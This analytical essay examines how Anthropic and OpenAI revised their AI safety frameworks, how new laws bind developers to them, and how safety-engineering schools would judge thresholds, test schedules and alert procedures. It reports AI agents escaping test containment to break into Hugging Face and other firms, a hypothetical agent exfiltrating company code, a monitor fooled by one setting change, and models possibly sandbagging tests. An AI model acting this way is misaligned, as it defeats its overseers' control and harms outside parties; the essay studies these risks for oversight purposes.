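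Anthropic first promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. It grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, records later changes to the policy.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
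|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three; a reasoned case that a model is safe replaces tests specified in advance | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests, and fixed tests go out of date |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels |
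| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not hold against sophisticated insiders | Misuse is likelier to come through users who get past a model's guards than through theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more unconditional pledge to hold back without adequate safeguards; new Risk Reports and roadmaps | A careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research revised twice; new powers for an oversight trust | The threshold was hard to define |

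Anthropic's 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced many detailed instructions with general ones. Version 1.0 had specified, for example, how much computing power staff should spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. In Hale and colleagues' terms, Anthropic moved from action rules towards goals. Its reason is plausible, because an outdated test gives false comfort. But it is much harder for an outsider to check whether a company's general case for safety is good enough than whether the company ran a particular test by a particular date.

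The timing of version 2.2 also attracted suspicion. Eight days after it took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. The argument about insiders may well be correct, but narrowing a standard shortly before it first applies makes it harder for a company to persuade people that it would have made the same change a year earlier.

Version 3.0 changed much more, separating what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic says this situation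 had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also judged that its earlier policy had only partly succeeded. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, it had hoped that competitors would copy the policy and governments would build on it. Other companies did write frameworks, and legislators drew on the idea. But there was still no agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had acted slowly.

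According to the same newspaper, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. This summary simplifies the policy a little. An appendix to the policy lists the situations in which Anthropic still makes commitments, and it applies mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

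| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay if necessary |
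| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which two competitors are a few months behind, one is careful, and nobody outside the other knows what it does. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, so it has no commitment to delay. It may still choose to, and since version 3.1 it has written that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. The important change is to the default. Under the old pledge, Anthropic had to hold back unless its safeguards were adequate. The new commitments apply only when it has good evidence about other companies, which it admits it will often lack.

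Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes later agreements harder between companies and between companies and governments. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. He credits the company for announcing the change before it had to break the pledge in practice. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new version, defends it on the grounds that the specific commitments were a mistake in the first place and that ambitious goals work better.

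In a second article, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic would partly agree, since it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets and "not hard commitments". One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method that found ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026. That is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had reached it.

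Not all four versions since February have loosened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on Anthropic's board, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed something from the public version of a Risk Report. But it also reduced the group of employees entitled to read the complete text from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people.

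### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. OpenAI graded each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and promised not to release a model above medium. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), kept only the High and Critical levels. It allows OpenAI to release a High model with sufficient safeguards. This is a smaller change than it seems, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

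A clause about competitors was more significant. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Ten months later, Anthropic gave its competitors' behaviour as the reason for withdrawing its own pledge. Experts were divided over OpenAI's new version, and several praised the company for publishing it at all. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the same month as Fortune's report, found the new structure more sensible than the old one. It also welcomed the attention to AI systems that might work against their developers inside the company, but complained that OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. Without that, it said, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

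OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks because, it said, persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz was unconvinced in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the framework's first version had defined a critical level of persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In May 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject, now called "harmful manipulation", in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements. That framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none yet for manipulation, which OpenAI prefers to address by monitoring models after release.

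The largest changes followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and it was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the agents must have been running on models rated High at most. The framework's strictest rules for development therefore did not yet apply to them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the following weeks the company put its largest planned training run on hold and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on models intended for release. It also required stronger isolation for any work in which a model runs code. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all training and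 evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

That is a real drawback, and it fits the pattern in which organisations add rules after an accident. But besides forbidding what had just gone wrong, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) treats this as the announcement of a rewrite.

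Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out what had changed by 18 November. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. Staff also write safety cases, a method that Rae and colleagues found almost nobody had evaluated in other industries. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These rules are in blog posts, and the latest numbered version of the framework still appears to be the one from April 2025. Somebody who read only that version would not know about the newer, stricter rules.

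### Late work, disputed thresholds and withdrawn pledges

The known shortfalls differ a lot in seriousness, though people often describe them all as broken promises. The mildest are late or incomplete procedures. When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and might have left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that neither had made its models meaningfully more dangerous. This is probably right about the delay, but it is harder to know what a better test would have found. The same update doubled the interval between full evaluations. Anthropic cited the quality of its tests as the reason, but a longer interval also makes a missed date less likely.

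The gap in OpenAI's monitoring was more serious, though not clearly a breach. OpenAI had monitored only the runs it considered risky enough, and the July incident showed that the others needed monitoring too. A framework cannot prevent this kind of mistake if the developer also decides where the framework applies.

Disputes over compliance are usually about what the text means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken Californian law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity, and the group read OpenAI's safety framework as requiring those safeguards for any model with that rating. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were required only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's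 wording was ambiguous.

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. It defines a dramatic speedup as progress at twice the expected rate, and also twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible main cause. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and two such years bring an 81-fold gain. So a company could double its researchers' productivity and still be a long way from the threshold.

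Anthropic revised this definition on 8 July 2026 to specify that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of a runaway process, in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next. That aim is reasonable, but the revision also made the threshold harder to cross.

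METR then reviewed part of the company's August *Risk Report* (2026), with access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

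The estimated range of 1.3 to 3 spans the threshold of 2, so it can't settle whether Anthropic was late. It does show that the company was close enough to the threshold to need a margin for error. METR noted that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would help others go faster.

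On 2 November, in documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. A document about its newest released model, dated one day before the second filing, states that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

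Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop, but it does require outside review of any Risk Report that covers such models and has important information removed. The company's plans for stronger security, closer logging of its own AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave also apply. Whether the conditional pledge to delay now applies depends on how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic believes it is.

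The remaining shortfalls are commitments that the companies rewrote or withdrew before anyone could catch a breach. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to hold back, its three-month testing cycle and its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and added the clause about competitors. Both published the new texts, and Anthropic gave its reasons in most cases. A reader who checks either company only against its current document will find few violations, because the withdrawn promises are no longer in it.

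### Laws that hold developers to their own texts

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked little more than its reputation. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company that breaks its own published rules can therefore also be breaking the law, and the attorney general can seek penalties.

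New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach, and Illinois has followed with SB 315. In the European Union, companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to set measurable tiers for each serious risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The code helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which sets the fines.

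| Law | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| European Union, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with yearly sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million in Europe, but would have to commit hundreds of violations in California to owe as much.

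These laws bind a company to whatever its framework currently contains. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and OpenAI has written the same deadline into its own procedure. A company can therefore lawfully remove a limit it finds inconvenient, provided it does so openly and before crossing it. Outsiders then get a dated record and a stated reason, which is more than the Tokaimura plant's regulator got when the operator wrote the buckets into its manual.

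The companies also choose which document is the legal one. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the better-known *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) described as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in a separate document, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company may therefore breach its better-known document without breaching the one a court would look at. The gap is narrower for cyber risk at OpenAI, whose two documents define the most dangerous level of capability in almost the same words. But OpenAI reserves the right to define catastrophic risk differently in each.

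Anthropic and OpenAI now want rules that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. In November 2026, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps the company had already taken voluntarily. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed common safety standards, under which a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the details. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some kinds of improvement. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures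 OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

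## Applying each position to AI developers' commitments

An AI developer that has promised to run a test by a certain date, or to have a safeguard in place at a certain level of capability, will eventually have a reason to depart from that promise. Safety engineers who share Leveson's outlook have begun to examine the frameworks in which developers make such promises, but nobody seems to have published a Safety-II analysis of one under that name. The questions a Safety-II reader would ask a developer are therefore inferred from what Hollnagel, Dekker, Provan and their colleagues wrote about hospitals, aircraft and other workplaces.

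### Safety engineers on frontier AI

Leveson's method for finding hazards, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), builds on her accident model, STAMP. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried STPA on an imaginary AI company. He had noticed that developers' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of finding hazards, but no systematic method. In his test case, taken from other researchers, the company lets an AI agent run research experiments without knowing whether it can trust the agent, and wants to stop the agent from sending the company's code to outsiders.

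An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. She then maps who or what controls each process and what feedback they get, considers how each control action could become unsafe, and works out why that might happen. To find the unsafe actions, she goes through four prompts. Mylius applied them to actions such as shutting the agent down, but they fit a capability evaluation just as well:

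| How a control action can be unsafe | Example for a capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Nobody carries it out | Staff skip the tests because the model is only for internal use |
| Somebody carries it out, but it misleads | Weak prompting misses an ability, and managers conclude that the model lacks it |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The results arrive after staff have started relying on the model |
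| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Testers give the model two hours for a task that it could finish in ten |

In one of Mylius's scenarios, the security team catches the agent trying to send code out, but delays the shutdown because the company wants the research finished. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough. The code gets out, and the company sets a precedent for overriding its security rules for business reasons. The scenario resembles drift as Dekker describes it, although Mylius reached it with Leveson's method.

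The scenario is hypothetical, and Mylius recommends a pilot study inside a real company. The practical evidence he cites comes from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects in the company's own services. Fixing these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it concerns the reliability of online services. STPA's advantage over other structured methods is also unclear, and Mylius accepts that they might find the same problems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to people losing control of AI systems but does not compare it with other methods.

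Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who have experience with aircraft software and other critical systems, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has crashed because its systems failed to meet their safety requirements. They attribute the crashes to requirements that missed a hazard, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. They found that AI developers' frameworks neglected the work of making sure requirements cover the hazards, and relied on testing and adjusting the model.

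They also describe a hard limit that doesn't require anyone to understand the whole system. Nuclear engineers define a "protection envelope", a safe range for a few things they can measure, such as temperature, pressure and flow. A simple, separate system enforces it. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a fixed list of the networks and files it can reach, enforced by a separate program. OpenAI's stricter isolation since the summer of 2026 is a step in this direction.

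*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the application closest to the New View and draws on both Dekker and Vaughan. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies face the same pressures as NASA before *Challenger* and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They say companies compete to release products, treat past success as proof of safety, and are organised so that warnings don't reach the people who could act on them, while outside oversight weakens. They conclude that adding rules is unlikely to be enough, because organisations can drift while following their rules.

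Dekker would agree with this conclusion, but several of their remedies would appeal more to Leveson. These include safety staff whom product managers cannot overrule, a written answer to every safety objection, and evaluators who don't take money from the companies they evaluate. They admit that, because they selected three disasters, they can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly.

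The word "resilience" also appears often in writing about AI, usually in a different sense from Hollnagel's. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses it for security measures that limit what an uncontrolled AI could do, and for society's ability to survive its own emergency response. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that companies, governments and cloud providers file plans in advance for what each will do if prevention fails. These proposals are worthwhile, but they are about surviving a failure. Hollnagel is mainly interested in how people keep ordinary work from failing, and a company could be good at one of these and bad at the other.

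### A capability threshold

A capability threshold is a good candidate for a fixed limit, mainly because wrongly departing from it could do enormous harm and staff cannot see the danger in their daily work. But staff can only estimate whether a model has reached the threshold.

A Safety-II reader would therefore ask how staff decide in practice that a model is below the threshold. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) cites research suggesting that safety evaluation in industry is often improvised, and that practitioners rarely share the internal tools they build. If so, the published threshold is work-as-imagined. In practice, whether a model is judged to be below it depends on many small judgements, such as which tasks to include, how long to spend on prompting and whether a near miss counts. This reader would want to watch staff make those judgements.

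She would also treat a borderline result as information about the threshold. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a threshold's credibility and create pressure to relax it. A threshold that keeps triggering costly safeguards for harmless models may not last long, so it's fair to ask whether the rule helps.

A critic would start with the hazard the threshold is supposed to control. Mylius suggests using hazard analysis to decide where thresholds need to be. The analyst looks for unsafe actions that become possible only when a model has a certain ability, and the company sets the threshold accordingly. Each threshold would then have a specific reason, and anyone who wanted to move it would have to show that the reason no longer held.

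The critic would also want a safety margin. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks, none newer than March 2025, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for MIRI, a research institute that is very pessimistic about advanced AI. They object that several developers treat a model's test results as the limit of what it can do, when it may be able to do more.

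*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation must do more than let people raise a concern. It must agree beforehand to treat that concern as decisive, instead of arguing about it afresh each time. A threshold is such an agreement, and it loses most of its value if the company reopens the argument whenever a model gets close to it.

To be able to pause training, a developer also has to prepare for the cost. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause if necessary. Collman and colleagues point out that this promise was missing from the policy by March 2025, and that no other framework they reviewed had ever contained one.

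Leveson's approach also gives a reason not to rely too much on thresholds of any kind. Bloomfield and Rushby, like Kroll and colleagues, insist that safety is a property of a whole system and its surroundings. The models that broke into Hugging Face were below OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks, and they did harm because the test environment failed to contain them. A limit on what a model can reach, rather than on its capabilities, would have covered that case.

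### An evaluation timetable

A promise to test every model within a certain number of months is much easier to check than a threshold, and for the same reason it is easier to satisfy on paper. A Safety-II reader would ask what staff leave out when the deadline is close. A team that needs ten days to try every known technique for drawing out a model's abilities, but has six, can finish on time by skipping some techniques. Its report then looks better than a late one but contains less information.

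She would also ask why a date slipped. The team may be too small, or the new model may have made half the old tests useless. Repeated delays for the same reason suggest that the interval doesn't fit the work. But a fixed date helps by giving the evaluation staff a claim on people and computers when everyone else wants them for the next release. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations in a permanent rush make up for delays by cutting into safety margins.

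For a critic, the hazard is that people keep relying on an old test result after the model has changed. A fixed testing schedule controls this only indirectly. Having the results before anyone releases the model, or gives it new powers inside the company, usually matters more. The critic would let somebody outside the release team grant an extension after seeing how much the model had changed since its last full test. If it had changed a lot, the critic might well want the test earlier than the schedule requires.

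### A detailed working procedure

OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes is a good example of a detailed procedure.

A Safety-II reader would ask when the clock starts, what counts as showing that an alert is false, and what happens to someone who pauses an expensive training run over a false alert. She would also look at how long staff take to clear alerts. If unusually many clearances came in the 28th and 29th minutes, staff would probably be finding an excuse to clear the alert before the deadline instead of finding its cause. If staff often needed 45 minutes because the logs load slowly, the company should make them load faster.

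The hazard here is an agent that goes on acting beyond its permissions while people discuss it. A critic would therefore ask how the 30-minute limit was chosen, since an agent that can copy a database in five minutes needs a shorter one. She would let the person on duty pause the agent before the limit but not after it, and she would want evidence that staff can recognise a real alert. If only one of 200 alerts a month were real, somebody who cleared them all without looking would be right 99.5% of the time, so the company would have to plant some realistic alerts to find out who was checking.

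The two readings are compatible here, and there is already some evidence that this sort of inspection works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR, the evaluation nonprofit, placed a staff member inside Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to attack some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents. In one case, changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. A rule about answering alerts cannot help if the alert never appears. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

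This is the closest anyone has come to observing work-as-done at an AI company, but METR's evaluator was looking for ways to defeat a safeguard, not watching how things usually go right. Someone who only watched ordinary work might never have found the flaw.

### A late evaluation and a raised threshold

Suppose a developer has promised to test its newest model for dangerous abilities every 90 days, and to apply much stricter security to any model that succeeds at at least 50 of 100 simulated cyberattacks. In spring, the developer finishes the tests on day 93. In summer, the model succeeds at 47 of the attacks, and that number is rising by about five a month. The developer then raises the threshold from 50 to 60. The delay resembles the one Anthropic disclosed in 2024, but the rest is invented.

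A Safety-II reader would ask why the tests ran late. Perhaps one of them broke, and the team took three days to repair it instead of reporting a result it didn't trust. That would be a good adjustment, and punishing the team for it would teach them to report on day 90 even if the tests weren't working. Provan and colleagues' approach supports this reading if the company also held back the model's release for three days, because it gave up output for the sake of a safeguard.

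The critic would ask what people were doing with the model during the delay. If staff kept using it as before, the delay hardly mattered. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 68% in 90 days and 71% in 93, so nearly all of the risk comes from the 90-day interval itself. But if the company released the model on day 90 as planned, the public had an untested model for three days. The company's log might record both cases as "three days late", although Mylius's method would flag only the second as a control action in the wrong order. Both readers would probably accept the first kind of delay if the company recorded the reason, and both should worry if the next evaluation took 100 days and nobody remarked on it.

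The raised threshold postpones the stricter security by about two months, but it could still be an honest correction. Suppose the team discovers that solutions to 20 of the attacks had been on the internet, and that the model had solved 17 of these, perhaps from memory. A Safety-II reader would be pleased that somebody had looked into a strange result.

The critic would reply that the fault the team found in the test is no reason to move the threshold. Without the 20 leaked attacks, the model succeeds at 30 of 80, or 37.5%, which is below the original threshold of 50%. Anyone with access to the results can check this calculation. The company could replace the leaked attacks and keep its promise exactly as written.

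Changing the test to suit the result can be just as dangerous. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt it. The bank's risk staff changed the assumptions in their model, and about two and a half years later rising rates contributed to the bank's collapse. So a critic would ask whether the AI company would have looked for leaked attacks if the AI model had scored 20.

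In other cases the threshold may be wrong. For example, companies that run power grids might have improved their defences so much that a model of this ability was no longer a serious threat to them. The critic would want evidence for this that doesn't depend on the model, judged by somebody without a stake in the release. The company could also keep the old threshold for the current model and apply the new one to the next. This would mean some unnecessary security for one model if the old threshold was too strict, but it would give people time to find out whether the new one is too loose.

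Outsiders will be suspicious when a developer raises a threshold just before a model would cross it. How suspicious they should be depends on when honest developers revise their thresholds. Suppose 1,000 developers each have a model one month from crossing a threshold, and 100 of them would raise the threshold merely to avoid crossing it. Suppose 40 of those 100 do so that month. If the 900 honest developers revise upwards at random times, perhaps 18 of them will also raise theirs that month, and 40 of the 58 raises, or 69%, will be evasions. But a threshold gets most attention when a model approaches it. If 180 honest developers raise theirs that month, only 40 of the 220 raises, or 18%, will be evasions. A developer that reviewed its thresholds on a fixed date each year would make its honest corrections much easier to recognise.

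In this case, the people loosening the rule also wrote it and profit from the change. In the New View's usual examples, by contrast, nurses and mechanics depart from rules that somebody else wrote and seldom gain much by it. Barkett and colleagues note that the AI companies define, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them, and compare this with Boeing, whose own employees did much of the safety certification that American regulators nominally oversaw. Collman and colleagues add that competition gives developers a strong incentive to play down risk. Dekker's reason for trusting the people closest to the work may justify listening to the staff who run the evaluations, but it doesn't extend to the executives who decide whether to move a threshold, because they are in the position of the distant managers he distrusts.

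### What there is to learn from

Monitoring, testing and security at an AI company produce plenty of ordinary successes to study, so Safety-II should transfer fairly well to procedures like the one for alerts. It transfers badly to thresholds, because a developer releases only a few major models a year. Even after 12 releases without a catastrophe, the true risk per release could be as high as 22% (with 95% confidence). That calculation also assumes that the models are alike, but each new one is usually more capable. Barkett and colleagues rightly want companies to treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof".

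Developers have no record of near-catastrophes to study. Mengesha argues that other fields, such as nuclear safety, developed much of their ability to coordinate by dealing with real events over decades. He thinks AI developers can't or shouldn't learn this way, because the harm could be too severe and come too fast.

AI developers do have some smaller incidents to learn from. Charnock and colleagues list five intrusions that came to light in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organisations, and one of Meta's models compromised another company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that case studies of incidents have already improved researchers' understanding of how to respond to them. But all five intrusions happened during cybersecurity tests in which models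 got out of the environment meant to contain them, so developers can learn a lot from them about containment but almost nothing about biological weapons or runaway AI research.

Leveson's approach has an advantage here because hazard analysis needs no record of accidents. But it does need knowledge of the hazard, and AI developers have much less of this than the engineers at Tokaimura, who knew how uranium behaves in a wide tank. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that engineers lack detailed knowledge of how a trained model works, and that a general-purpose model's eventual uses are unknown when the company builds it. Collman and colleagues argue that any list of foreseeable dangers will be incomplete, and warn that capable models may deliberately do badly on tests. Neither Leveson's methods nor Hollnagel's were designed for a hazard that might conceal itself during testing.

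Outsiders can make up for some of the missing experience if they can watch the work, but so far they have had little time or access. After the Hugging Face break-in, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days inside OpenAI. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that they take unresolved concerns to the company's board. Barkett and colleagues suggest copying aviation's anonymous, no-blame reports so that companies can learn from one another's near misses.

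### Whether penalties make promises vaguer

Laws such as California's SB 53 penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. A company can reduce this risk by following its rules or by writing rules that are hard to break. It could easily break "We will test every model within 90 days" by accident, but "we will test models at appropriate intervals" is almost impossible to break. If lawyers have the last word, the company may choose the vaguer wording, in which case the law will have made the framework worse.

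Mengesha gives a related reason to expect vagueness that doesn't depend on fines. He argues that companies resist precise triggers because these expose their trade-offs and limit managers' discretion, and that ambiguity helps them deal with regulators and competitors. This argument from incentives is plausible, but he does not test it by comparing frameworks.

The history of the frameworks gives the theory mixed support. Ambiguity has been useful to OpenAI, which was accused of breaking the law and defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by pointing to the unclear wording of its own framework. But Anthropic replaced many detailed instructions with general ones in October 2024, more than a year before SB 53 took effect, and had dropped its promise to prepare for a pause by March 2025. Fear of fines under that law can hardly explain either change. The maximum fine is also small compared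 with the cost of delaying a major model, though being found to have broken the law could hurt a company in other ways.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite effect. Hale and colleagues note that a firm can tell at once whether it is complying with a detailed rule, whereas a broad goal leaves both the firm and the inspector unsure. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer "we will publish a report every six months" to "we will keep catastrophic risk low". In shipping and fish farming, worry about liability led to more detailed paperwork. Penalties may therefore push developers towards precise but undemanding promises, which outsiders could easily mistake for progress.

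Precise promises may also move to documents that the law doesn't cover. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts is as specific as anything in its frameworks, but OpenAI published it in a blog post while SB 53 was in force. It may have chosen a blog post only because one is quicker to write. It would be more worrying if the rule were still missing from the legal document after its next revision.

Legal risk can also discourage openness, because an evaluator inside a company collects information that a court might demand. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, an American bank that had to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as outside assessments are voluntary, a company that admits evaluators takes on a risk that a more secretive competitor avoids.

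Lawmakers can limit the problem by specifying what a framework must contain, so that a vague one is itself a violation. The EU's code of practice already does this in part by requiring measurable risk tiers. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Auditors need something definite to check, which should discourage vagueness, but the need to make work auditable is also one of the causes of excessive paperwork on ships.

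Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn of a similar danger with safety cases, which can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that merely approves what the company has already decided. They want developers to build the argument from the start of a model's development and keep revising it, and they object to a proposal to turn such arguments into fixed standards. An auditor could check in an afternoon whether a safety case exists, but judging its quality would take much longer.

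Researchers could test whether penalties make companies' promises vaguer. METR's count of what the frameworks contained dates from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Researchers could repeat that count each year, separating promises that an outsider could catch a company breaking from the rest. If these checkable promises became rarer among companies covered by the new laws but not among others, that would be fairly good evidence that the penalties were responsible.
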